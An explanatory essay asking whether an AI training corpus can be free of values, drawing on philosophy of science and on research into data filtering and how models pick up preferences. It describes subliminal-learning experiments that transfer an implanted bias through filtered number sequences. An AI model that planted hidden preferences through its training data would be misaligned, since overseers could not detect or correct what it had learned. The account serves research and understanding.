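# Can a training corpus be free of values and goals?

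## What would it mean for a training corpus to be free of values and goals?

A training corpus is the text or other data from which an AI model learns. For a large language model, a system that produces text, the corpus usually contains a vast number of documents from across the internet, including news, fiction, forum arguments, scientific papers and computer code. In much of this material, people praise, blame, recommend or plan. One idea for building safer AI is to leave such material out and train a narrow system only on code, technical documentation or science, in the hope that it will do its job without acquiring goals of its own. Whether a suitable corpus exists depends largely on what "free of values" means, and the phrase can mean at least four things.

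Developers collect, clean and filter data, then use it to pretrain the model. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives the beginning of a document and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the right token becomes slightly more probable next time. Over billions or trillions of examples, the model learns a great deal this way. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a worked multiplication, which a model needs some grasp of multiplication to continue correctly.

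Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, as in an exam paper. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of AI capabilities and risks, gives the example of a general model that developers train further on radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and the developers' procedure rewards some and penalises others. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly, or from people who compare two answers and pick the better one. These people's recorded choices are also a training corpus, collected to convey preferences.

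### Evaluation and purpose in ten lines of code

Values are easy to spot in a political speech. They are harder to spot in the kind of text that a narrow system would learn from, such as this invented sorting function:

```python
def sort_scores(scores):
    """Return the scores from lowest to highest, for the weekly report."""
    result = list(scores)
    for i in range(1, len(result)):
        j = i
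        while j > 0 and result[j - 1] > result[j]:
            result[j - 1], result[j] = result[j], result[j - 1]
            j -= 1
    return result
assert sort_scores([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]
```

The line under the function's name is a docstring, a description for human readers. The next seven lines copy the list and move each score left until no larger score comes before it. The last line is a test that stops the program if the function returns anything other than 1, 2, 3. Suppose the programmer also attached a commit message, a short note explaining the change to colleagues: "Replace messy sort with a clean one that leaves the caller's list alone."

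| Part | Evaluation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Name | None | Says what the function does for its user |
| Docstring | None | Says what the result is for: the weekly report |
| A working line such as `j -= 1` | None | None on its own |
| Test | Borderline: it sets a standard for the output | Shows what the function has to achieve |
| Commit message | "Messy", "clean" | Says what the programmer was trying to do |

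Evaluation here means judging something to be good or bad, better or worse, whether or not the judgement is moral. For *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), five annotators compared pairs of sentences and said whether anyone's action, choice or work was being judged. If so, they rated separately how far the difference was moral, prudential, aesthetic, epistemic (about knowledge) or a matter of etiquette. By that procedure, calling something "messy" plainly judges somebody's work, mostly on aesthetic and prudential grounds, and its moral score would be close to zero. The test is harder to classify because it sets a standard that a result can meet or miss, but nobody's work is judged until someone runs it.

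Searching for value words will not settle such cases. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a collection of moralizing passages from many kinds of text, starts from a dictionary of moral words, but under its annotation rules, containing one of these words is not enough to make a passage moralizing. Value words can also mislead in code, where a variable called `best` may hold only the smallest number so far.

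### Four meanings of "free of values"

From the weakest demand to the strongest, someone who calls a corpus value-free might mean:

- No evaluative sentences: nothing in the corpus judges anything to be good or bad.
- No value-driven choices: no judgement about what is good or important shaped what people wrote or what the compilers included.
- No recoverable values: nobody could work out from the data what its makers cared about.
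- No learned preferences: training on the data gives a model no preferences.

Without its commit message, the sorting function contains no evaluative sentences, except perhaps in the test. It still reflects value-driven choices. The programmer picked a method that is easy to read but slow on long lists, and chose to copy the input. Later, somebody decided that the file was worth including. People who compile training corpora make such decisions about whole collections. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they filter data to reduce harmful content and to improve the representation of different topics and sources, which requires judging what is harmful and what deserves a place. Some philosophers of science go further and argue that even accepting a factual claim involves a judgement about how bad it would be to be wrong, a problem they call inductive risk.

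A choice can rest on values without leaving any trace of them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) makes this point about robots. People arrange the rooms they live in to suit themselves, so a robot can infer some of their preferences from the room alone. But it can infer only the preferences that affected the room. If people would have left the room the same whatever they thought of carpets, the robot can't learn from it what they thought of carpets. Similarly, a reader of the sorting function can guess that its author wanted to leave other people's data undisturbed, because the copy in the third line serves that end, but can't tell whether the author thinks anyone should be ranking scores every week.

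The guesses improve with more text. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had language models guess from posts on the forums Debate.org and Reddit whether each author was a Republican or a Democrat. They scored the answers with F1, a measure of accuracy on which random guessing gets about 0.5 here. Using posts outside the politics category, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.685 for Debate.org users and 0.799 for Reddit users. It scored 0.698 using only Debate.org posts about science. Accuracy stayed strong when the researchers used classifiers to remove texts that might be political. But when GPT-4o judged the Reddit texts one at a time instead of pooled together, it scored only 0.606. A single sorting function probably reveals very little, while a team's whole archive probably reveals rather more.

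Recovering values is also a matter of degree, even from data collected to record preferences. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an algorithm that searches for a short list of written principles that would reproduce a given set of choices between pairs of answers. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, object that such data record choices but not the reasons for them, and that a list of principles doesn't specify how to combine them. They applied the same principles in two ways, with a language model as judge and by majority vote, and the results agreed only 73% of the time. An outsider may well recover a plausible set of values that differs from the one the makers held.

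Data can look free of values to any human reader and still change what a model prefers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, fine-tuned a model to favour a particular animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, filtered them, and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. The second model became more likely than a control model to name that animal. They then replaced the numbers with ones drawn at random, preserving only how often each number occurred. Between 40 and 92% of the effect remained in Pythia-160M, a small research model, and between 5 and 36% in the larger OLMo-1B.

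Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had found the effect fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also tended to fade when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the weights, so "artifact" looks too strong in general. But their model was very small, and the numbers came from a model with a deliberately implanted bias. Nothing here suggests that an ordinary column of figures would do the same. The experiment does establish that a corpus can contain no evaluative sentences and still fail the demand for no learned preferences.

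Conversely, it seems possible for a corpus full of evaluation to produce a model without preferences, which is a reason not to rank the four demands so that failing a lower one means failing all the higher ones. Marks and colleagues wrote a request whose task depends on a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the model is to calculate a dice probability, and if it lands tails, to write a program for poisoning a city's water. They then had the model continue the text at the point where the coin lands. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's trained assistant, wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave each side about even odds. Pretraining corpora are full of evaluation, yet the base model showed no preference on this measure. The test was built around tasks that the finished assistant likes or dislikes, though, and the base model might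 show a preference on a different test.

Whether a corpus meets the standard of "no learned preferences" also depends on the model trained on it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, leaned towards words of agency (roughly, achievement) when built on the base model Llama and towards words of communion (roughly, fellowship) when built on Gemma. In one family of such models, a striking gap remained after training on more than 630,000 human preferences. A preference that shows up after fine-tuning may therefore date from pretraining, so finding out whether a particular dataset caused it requires comparing the model before and after training on that dataset.

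### Representing a goal, imitating someone who has it, and pursuing it

The word "preferences" is also ambiguous. A model can represent a goal, meaning that its internal activity carries information about what somebody wants. It can imitate a person who has the goal by producing the text that person would write. Or it can pursue the goal by selecting outputs for the outcomes they bring about. A chess commentator, for example, represents both players' plans without pursuing either.

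Language models readily learn to represent values and character traits. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that next-token prediction on web text is enough to produce separate internal directions for five kinds of moral concern. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds directions that correspond to character traits within the first 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3, an openly documented model. If "free of goals" meant that a model trained on the corpus would never represent a goal, hardly any human writing would qualify. Even the sorting function might not qualify, since a model that represents the function's purpose will predict its last line better.

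As an example of imitation, Marks and colleagues quote a base model's short story in which David, who secretly wants a job, writes his ex-colleague Linda a lukewarm reference for the same job. The story only makes sense if David has a goal, but this doesn't imply that the base model wants him to get the job.

It is harder to establish that a model pursues a goal. Marks and colleagues describe agency, roughly, as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. Success at a task is weak evidence of agency, because it may reflect skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how fully a model uses its capabilities towards a given goal, and finds that most models fall short of full use. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language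 Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal representations of a model moving through a grid towards a target. The model encoded a coarse map of its own position and the target's, and its moves broadly fitted that map. They state that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems, so any claim that a model pursues something is provisional.

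In the sorting function example, a model represents the programmer's goal if something inside it tracks that the list should end up in order. It imitates the programmer if it writes the next commit message in the same brisk tone. To show that it pursues the goal, we would want to see it run the test and, when the test fails, try different repairs until the list is sorted. The animal experiment is closer to imitation, since Tang and colleagues measured how probable the animal's name became after prompts about favourites and gave the model no chance to act for the animal's sake. Training may turn imitation into pursuit, but showing that would need separate evidence.

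### Counting the values in a dataset

The most direct way to find out what values a corpus contains is to label it. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, did this for three public datasets used in training assistants. They searched journals of philosophy, ethics and technology studies for "human value", narrowed 2,361 papers to 120, and grouped the values discussed there under seven headings. Five annotators then gave one heading to each of 6,501 entries from a set of conversations that Anthropic had published, with these results:

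| Value | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 2,403 | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 1,999 | 30.7% |
| Duty and accountability | 619 | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 495 | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 396 | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 386 | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 203 | 3.1% |

On a trial batch of 200 entries, the annotators agreed closely (0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then trained a classifier on the labels and ran it over all three datasets, about 410,000 texts. Wisdom and knowledge were the most common values in all three datasets, and justice and rights were the least common. In OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, their shares were 78% and 0.04%. Ike Obi, the lead author, concluded in The Next Web's *Research shows AI datasets have human values blind spots* (2025) that the data lean towards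 information and utility at the expense of civic and social values, though he noted that the companies might no longer use those versions of the datasets.

The broad lean is believable, but the small numbers are less reliable. When people checked 500 of the classifier's labels, 84% were right. The 0.04% figure for the WebGPT set represents only about eight texts, and a 16% error rate could easily add or remove that many. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) raises the general problem that researchers now use value classifiers to measure how common a value is, even though good classification scores do not guarantee accurate counts.

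Of the four meanings, a count like this is most relevant to "no evaluative sentences", but it measures even that crudely. The seven totals add up to exactly 6,501, so every entry received a value. One entry under wisdom and knowledge asks which branch of the military has the most personnel. That exchange contains no evaluation, and the label describes the user's purpose. An audit without a "none of these" option could not have found a value-free corpus even if one existed.

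The count also reveals little about what the makers of the data preferred. Anthropic's dataset pairs answers that human judges chose with answers they rejected, so the judges' preferences lie in the difference between the two. But wisdom and knowledge accounts for 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights for 1.76% of both. The labels seem to follow the topic of the conversation, which is much the same whichever answer was chosen. Obi and colleagues did not study the compilers' decisions or a model trained on the data, so their count cannot settle whether values drove those decisions or whether a model would learn preferences from the data. They add that their headings will not work for code or mathematics, so the audit could not cover the sorting function, including the word "messy".

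## Do the arguments against value-free science apply to a body of text?

Scientific writing looks like a good candidate for a corpus without values, because scientists have a professional norm of keeping their values out of their findings. Philosophers of science call this norm the value-free ideal, and Matthew Brown's *For Values in Science* describes a near consensus against it among those who specialise in the question. That consensus doesn't by itself show that no scientific corpus can be free of values, because the arguments behind it concern how scientists should decide what to accept, and a corpus contains only what they wrote down afterwards. An argument applies to the corpus only if the value behind a decision leaves a trace in the text.

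### What the ideal forbids and what it allows

The ideal of value-free science distinguishes epistemic values, which are standards for judging theories as knowledge, such as accuracy or simplicity, from non-epistemic values, which are moral, social, political or personal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* separates four stages at which values may affect research: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on that evidence, and spreading and applying the results. Hardly anyone objects to non-epistemic values in the first and last stages. A researcher may study malaria because it kills children, for example. The ideal also allows ethical limits on method, such as a ban on dangerous experiments on patients. It forbids letting non-epistemic values affect what counts as evidence or how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis.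 The malaria researcher's hope that a drug will save lives must not lead them to treat a weak trial as stronger evidence than it is.

Brown stresses that this is a claim about what scientists should aim at. Defenders can admit that scientists often fall short, and even that nobody could fully succeed. A critic therefore has to show that scientists would be wrong to aim at value-freedom even if they could achieve it.

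Even a perfectly value-free science, in the philosophers' sense, would produce a corpus that fails the demand for no value-driven choices, because values would still influence which subjects scientists study. The corpus would contain thousands of papers on the diseases that funders worry about and few on the others. Philip Kitcher, a critic of the value-free ideal whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, points out that most truths interest nobody, such as the total number of offsides in a minor football competition. Scientists look for truths worth having, so they have to judge which ones are.

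Hugh Lacey, who defends the ideal of value-free science, divides it into three parts. Impartiality means accepting theories only for epistemic reasons, neutrality means that the theories make no value statements, and autonomy means that the desire for knowledge sets the research agenda. Neutrality is a property of what somebody writes and impartiality is a property of decisions, so a paper could be neutral in every sentence even if its authors were not impartial in reaching their conclusions. Some critics attack neutrality, arguing that words like "dangerous" describe and evaluate at once, but the most influential arguments are against impartiality.

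### The cost of being wrong

The argument from inductive risk starts from the fact that scientists can err in two directions. Brown (2024), in *Four Traditions in the History of Values in Science (1867-2000)*, traces it back to the philosopher William James, who observed in 1896 that "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!" are different rules. Someone could satisfy the first by believing everything or the second by believing nothing, and logic alone does not determine how to balance them.

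Richard Rudner gave the argument its best-known form in 1953. Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, quotes the core of it, which runs as follows:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
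4. How strong is strong enough depends on "the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake".
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

Jeffrey illustrates the point with a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of ball bearings for roller skates. In his example, samples from both pass inspection, and the two batches are equally likely to be good. We might reasonably accept the bearings and reject the vaccine, because bad vaccine does more harm than bad bearings.

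Heather Douglas revived and strengthened the argument in *Inductive risk and values in science* (2000). She argues that scientists need non-epistemic values wherever they should consider the non-epistemic consequences of error. She bases this on ordinary responsibility. We blame reckless drivers for ignoring foreseeable harm, and in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* she finds no good reason to exempt scientists. She also argues that the problem arises before the final verdict, when scientists choose methods and record and interpret data.

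Her main case is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Researchers gave three groups of rats different doses, kept a fourth group as a control, and after two years examined slides of the animals' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other teams re-examined the slides and came to different conclusions about the cancer rates. Someone judging a doubtful slide can overlook real tumours, which makes dioxin look safer and leads to weak regulation, or see tumours that aren't there, which leads to needless regulation. An industry-sponsored re-examination in the 1990s contributed to weaker water-quality standards in Maine.

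Douglas says the argument doesn't apply where the uncertainty is negligible or where nobody could foresee the consequences of a mistake, and that it may not apply to some research pursued purely out of curiosity. She adds that this last category is unstable, since nuclear physics went from apparently useless to obviously momentous between December 1938 and February 1939. Still, the argument applies far more strongly to a corpus of toxicology than to a corpus of number theory.

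Douglas notes that scientific papers describe what the researchers did and rarely mention what they might have done instead, so a choice like the judgement about the slides can be hard to detect in a single paper. Someone who reads many studies in a narrow field can see such choices, because different teams proceed differently. A training corpus may well contain many such studies, so a model could pick up on differences that a reader of one paper would miss. But the differences alone don't show why the teams chose differently. A pathologist who fears overregulation and one who simply has a stricter definition of a tumour may report the same low count.

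### One body of evidence, two literatures

An invented example can show exactly how much a text reveals. Toxicologists are deciding whether to write that a substance is harmless. Let *p* be the probability, on their evidence, that it is. Let *c1* be how bad it would be to call the substance harmless when it is not, and *c2* how bad it would be not to call it harmless when it is.

If they write "harmless", they are wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c1*. If they withhold the word, the expected cost is *p* × *c2*. Writing it is at least as good when

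(1 − *p*) × *c1* ≤ *p* × *c2*, which rearranges to *p* ≥ *c1* / (*c1* + *c2*).

This applies the standard rule of choosing the action with the best expected outcome, which Jeffrey calls the Bayes criterion. Here is what it recommends for a substance with a 0.8 probability of being harmless:

| *c1* to *c2* | Threshold | Expected cost of asserting | Expected cost of withholding | Result at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
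| 9 to 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 | Withhold |
| 4 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Tie |
| 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | "Harmless" |
| 1 to 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 7.2 | "Harmless" |

Authors' values can clearly affect a text even when the authors have the same evidence and agree on the probability that a substance is harmless. Suppose one group considers wrongly calling it harmless nine times as bad as wrongly declining to, while another considers the two errors equally bad. If only the second group's literature contains the sentence "This substance is harmless", a model that learned from it would be more likely to write that sentence. ("Harmless" is itself partly evaluative, but the same would apply to "causes no tumours at this dose".)

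Inferring the values from the text is much harder. The sentence alone reveals almost nothing, since the cautious authors would also write it about a substance with a 0.99 probability of being harmless. If the paper also reports the probability of 0.8, a reader can infer that the authors count a false assertion as at most four times as bad as a wrongly withheld one. Judgments about many substances narrow the estimate. If authors in a field call every substance at 0.91 or above harmless and no substance at 0.89 or below, they count a false assertion as between about 8 and 10 times as bad as a wrongly withheld one.

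Even then, the reader has found the ratio that would explain the pattern, which may not be the ratio anyone held. Authors who weigh the costs at 9 to 1 but overestimate the probability as 0.92 will write "harmless", as the even-handed authors do. A journal might also impose the threshold by rule. Nor does a ratio show whose costs it represents, since authors who fear poisoning children and authors who fear a public retraction could both arrive at 9 to 1. Clifford and colleagues' objection to reconstructing principles from preference data applies here too.

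The example also shows that inductive risk matters most in contested research and very little in well-established results. The two literatures differ only on substances whose probability of being harmless is between 0.5 and 0.9. Above that range a substance is called harmless in both, and below it in neither. If a claim has a probability of 0.9999, authors would withhold it only if they considered a false assertion more than 9,999 times as bad as a wrongly withheld one.

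### Reporting probabilities instead of verdicts

Jeffrey rejected Rudner's first step. He thought scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all, but should assign probabilities and leave the decisions to others. He imagines a doctor who wants to use a batch of polio vaccine on children and a vet who wants to use it on pet monkeys. The doctor needs more certainty than the vet, so no single verdict that the batch is safe can serve both well. A single probability can serve both, because each can combine it with the consequences of a mistake in their own case.

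If the toxicologists followed this advice, both literatures would contain the same figure, 0.8, and the difference between them would disappear. Rudner had anticipated this move, arguing that reporting a probability of 0.8 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and that this hypothesis might also be wrong. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and said that these difficulties might be fatal to it.

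Brown distinguishes two versions of this regress. In the first, which runs downstream, the probability is uncertain, that uncertainty is itself uncertain, and so on. This version seems weaker, since the steps may soon become too small to matter, as Brown allows. The second runs upstream, to all the judgements scientists made before they could calculate any probability, such as whether each rat's liver contained a tumour. Douglas also gives the example of studies that rely on death certificates, which are particularly unreliable for a rare cancer called soft-tissue sarcoma. Nobody knows the error rate well, so researchers can't just carry it through to the final figure. Brown adds that errors at different stages may harm different people in different ways, and the laws of probability can't combine those harms even though they can combine the uncertainties.

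A scientist who hedges heavily is less likely to be wrong but also less useful to the people who asked. Brown argues that choosing the right amount of hedging again requires non-epistemic values. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise concludes that, for practical reasons, science advisers must make value judgements, though she thinks critics were right to fault Rudner's own argument.

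Jeffrey's proposal only partly defends the value-free ideal, because it removes the value judgement from the last step but leaves the earlier ones. It also hardly describes existing text at all, as Jeffrey himself saw. He remarked that textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a degree of confirmation. Most scientific writing consists of plain assertions that somebody considered well enough supported. A corpus that gave only probabilities would have to be newly written, and an AI system that reported only probabilities would still depend on the earlier value judgements in its data.

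### Choosing between theories

The argument from underdetermination starts from the premise that the same data may fit more than one theory, so it doesn't depend on the consequences of mistakes. For instance, data may show that two things occur together, while the theory is that one causes the other. If evidence and logic don't settle which theory to accept, something else has to. Helen Longino argues in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* that scientists bridge the gap between data and theory with background assumptions, so the same data can support different hypotheses in different contexts.

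The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn listed five values that scientists use to choose between theories: accuracy, consistency (with itself and with other accepted theories), breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (leading to new findings). These values can conflict. A complicated curve may pass closer to the data points than a simple one, and no formula determines how much accuracy a researcher should give up for simplicity. But on the usual view, such trade-offs are compatible with the ideal of value-free science, because all five values are epistemic.

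Longino doubts that the approved values, such as simplicity, are purely epistemic. She collects a rival list from feminist writing about science: empirical adequacy (roughly Kuhn's accuracy), novelty, ontological heterogeneity, mutuality of interaction, applicability to human needs, and the diffusion of power. A theory has ontological heterogeneity if it treats different kinds of things as equally real and important instead of reducing them to one basic kind. That is nearly the opposite of simplicity as many scientists understand it. Newton's mechanics, with its one kind of body, is simpler than the older Aristotelian account with four earthly elements. Preferring simplicity to heterogeneity requires a reason, and Longino (1995) argues in *Gender, politics, and the theoretical virtues* that in certain contexts the only available reasons are social and political. Phyllis Rooney also questions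 whether epistemic and non-epistemic values can be clearly separated. If Longino and Rooney are right, a scientist who follows only the approved values may be bringing in politics without noticing.

Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht (2023), in *Value-Free Ideal Is an Epistemic Ideal*, answer that a blurred line makes the ideal at most unattainable, and that an unattainable ideal can still be worth having. This is fair, but it helps less if the line is so unclear that scientists can't tell whether they are getting closer to the ideal. Brown mentions one influential definition that counts a value as epistemic if it promotes the discovery of truth in the circumstances. A political commitment would then count as epistemic whenever it helped researchers notice a bias, which most defenders of the ideal probably don't want.

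Epistemic values leave a much clearer trace in text than the consequences of errors do. Authors openly recommend an explanation for its simplicity, and the theories they keep tend to be the simpler ones. A model that predicts scientific writing well will presumably learn this pattern. So if "no recoverable values" covers epistemic values, ordinary scientific prose doesn't meet that standard. Any politics behind the preference is harder to recover from the text. A physicist who likes simple theories because they have predicted well in the past can write down the same equation as one who likes them out of deference to an exclusive tradition.

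Kathleen Okruhlik's version of the problem, which Brown sums up as "values in, values out", concerns which hypotheses get tested. Suppose patriarchal assumptions shape every hypothesis that researchers think of testing. Even a perfectly neutral method will then select the best of a biased set. This bias could affect even a claim that has passed every test, so restricting a corpus to well-established results would not remove it. The bias shows up only as missing hypotheses, and someone who has only that literature has nothing to compare it with. Brown's discussion of primatology suggests how a comparison can arise. The field concentrated on males before the 1970s, and later research took a different view. A reader could compare the two views in a corpus that includes both periods, but not in one that stops in 1965.

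### What the defenders can still say

Defenders of the value-free ideal have better arguments than the near consensus against it might suggest, and some of these arguments are stronger for a corpus than for science.

Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht accept that scientists sometimes ought to let non-epistemic values influence their conclusions, but deny that this refutes the value-free ideal. Showing that a just society would not have the most powerful economy reveals a conflict between two ideals, but doesn't refute the ideal of a just society. Similarly, they argue, inductive risk shows that an ethical duty can conflict with the value-free ideal, which is still a good epistemic ideal. Brown replies that scientists have both ethical and epistemic duties and need guidance on what to do all things considered, which an ideal that leaves out their ethical duties can't provide. Brown seems right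 about the conduct of science. But the reply rests on what scientists such as toxicologists owe the public, which is a separate question from whether a corpus contains values.

In a 1960 paper also covered by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaac Levi argued that people who join a scientific profession commit themselves to its standards of inference. If the standard is to reject a hypothesis when the result is statistically significant at the 5% level, an individual researcher has no ethical decision left to make. Whoever set the standard has made the value judgement instead. A shared standard would make a literature more uniform, and a model could learn that standard, but it could infer little from it about the values of the researchers who applied it.

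Tarun Menon and Jacob Stegenga offer what Brown considers some of the best recent defences of the value-free ideal. They interpret it as an instruction to eliminate "bifurcation points", where people with different values would draw different conclusions from the same evidence. The toxicologists' decision at 0.8 is a bifurcation point. Menon and Stegenga concede that eliminating such points is sometimes wrong, for example when it would take too many resources or delay urgent action. Brown objects that scientists must then use non-epistemic values to decide when to follow the instruction. He also points out an ambiguity. A value can make a difference, in that other values would have led to another conclusion, even if everybody in the field holds the same values and nobody disagrees.

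A value can pervade a science and be very hard to recover from its literature. Suppose all toxicologists treat one kind of error as nine times as bad as the other. This shared value shapes every borderline verdict, but no two papers disagree because of it. A reader could estimate the ratio if the papers published probabilities along with their verdicts. Without the probabilities, the value would be practically invisible.

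Another defence accepts that science is not value-free but holds that it can still be objective. Brown notes that many philosophers see no conflict between these positions. One argument for this is that concern about harm only ever makes scientists demand more evidence. Under the threshold formula, however, it can also make them demand less: when wrongly withholding a claim is nine times as bad as falsely asserting it, the threshold falls to 0.1. Douglas gives a real example from the emergency room, where doctors treat many people as possible heart attack patients who turn out not to be, because missing a real one is so much worse. Defenders could reply that science, unlike emergency medicine, has a minimum standard of evidence that no risk of harm may lower. That would save the argument for published research, but only where such a minimum exists and people keep to it.

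Douglas offers a firmer basis for objectivity. She holds that values may help determine how much evidence a claim needs but must never take the place of evidence. In the formula, the costs affect the threshold but not *p*. Two literatures written under this rule will give the same strength of evidence wherever they report it, even when they label the substance differently.

Lacey's defence of value-free science is probably the most useful one for somebody assembling a corpus. He locates value-free science in the established knowledge that fills textbooks, which scientists have accepted only after removing all reasonable doubt. Brown dismisses this as irrelevant to the science that people argue about, since regulators cannot wait for the extreme long run, but a corpus compiler often can. Leaving out the contested claims between 0.5 and 0.9 would remove most of the effect of inductive risk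 in the example. The compiler would still have to choose subjects, some hypotheses would still be missing, and deciding what counts as reasonable doubt may itself require a value judgement.

### From value-laden science to text that teaches values

"Science is value-laden, so its text teaches values" sounds like a single step. Applied to the toxicologists, it turns out to need several.

The first gap is between what scientists should do and what they did. Brown insists that the argument from inductive risk is about what scientists ought to consider, and authors may not have considered it. This gap is small, since authors who never think about the consequences of error still stop asking for evidence at some point, and that point will match some weighting of wrongly accepting a claim against wrongly rejecting it. But the weighting in the text may then not be a value that anyone holds on reflection.

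Next, the value must have changed the text, which in the example it did only for substances between 0.5 and 0.9. The change must also be regular enough for a model to learn. A model that sees both the evidence and the verdicts for many substances could learn the authors' threshold, while one that sees only the verdicts could learn which substances the authors called harmless, which is a set of factual claims.

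The largest gap is between a habit of assertion and a preference. A model that learns to write "harmless" whenever the evidence looks like 0.8, as the even-handed authors do, has acquired the habit. A preference would be, for example, treating a poisoning as no worse than needless caution whenever it has to choose. Predicting the authors' text requires the habit but doesn't obviously require the preference. One could test for the preference by giving the model decisions that look nothing like a toxicology paper, such as whether to close a well when there is a 20% chance of contamination, and comparing its choices with those it made before training. If the 1 to 1 ratio showed up there as well, the model would have learned something closer to a value from the text.

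So the inference needs the premise that, in training, models turn regularities in what authors assert into preferences of their own. Arguments about how science should be conducted cannot establish this. Douglas herself keeps evidence and values logically separate and accepts David Hume's rule that no statement of what ought to be follows from statements of what is. She argues that a descriptive statement can be made because of a value judgement, which can be true even if whoever learns the statement acquires no value from it.

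Even if the defenders of the value-free ideal are right, that doesn't show that scientific text is safe to learn from. The ideal doesn't cover what a learner does with a finding. If every scientist followed it, training on their work could still produce an effect like the one that Tang and colleagues got from numbers alone.

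## Do the choice of documents and the learning algorithm add values of their own?

Even if every sentence in every available document were neutral, someone would still have to choose which documents a model learns from, and the learning algorithm would still have to generalize to cases they don't cover. Either step could add values that no author put into the text. Researchers have measured some effects of the choice of documents. The case that the algorithm adds values rests mainly on philosophical argument, and philosophers disagree about whether an algorithm's assumptions are values at all.

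### From web pages to a corpus

Many large corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers extract the text, identify its language, remove duplicates and keep the pages that score well on some measure of quality. Many also remove text that a word list or an automatic classifier marks as toxic. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much of a random sample survives some common filters:

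| Filter | Share of text left |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% |
| No excessive repetition | 45.3% |
| Classifier for English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb recipe (these three and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline recipe (RefinedWeb, then duplicate removal and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

They applied the first three filters separately, each to the unfiltered sample.

Some of these choices plainly reflect what developers want. A team that wants a model to be good at English discards almost three quarters of the text. Removing duplicates is less neutral than it looks, because a text that a thousand websites copied then counts only once, however many people thought it worth copying.

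Even the rule about common words favours some kinds of writing. It requires at least two occurrences from a list of eight words, including "the", "to" and "and". The sorting function passes because its docstring contains "the" twice and "to" once. Without the docstring, the only listed word would be a single "and" in the code, and the rule would discard the function. The rule's designers intended it for web pages, but if someone applied it to code, the resulting corpus would contain an unusually large share of functions with a written explanation of their purpose.

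### Effects on who appears in the text

Quality filters usually keep pages that resemble a collection considered high quality. Two popular choices are Wikipedia and OpenWebText, a set of pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports a finding by Gururangan and colleagues that filters trained on these two collections tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

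Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, studied the people mentioned on web pages rather than the people who wrote them. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, linked the names to records of gender and origin, and counted the mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" is their label for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans.

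| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality, modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

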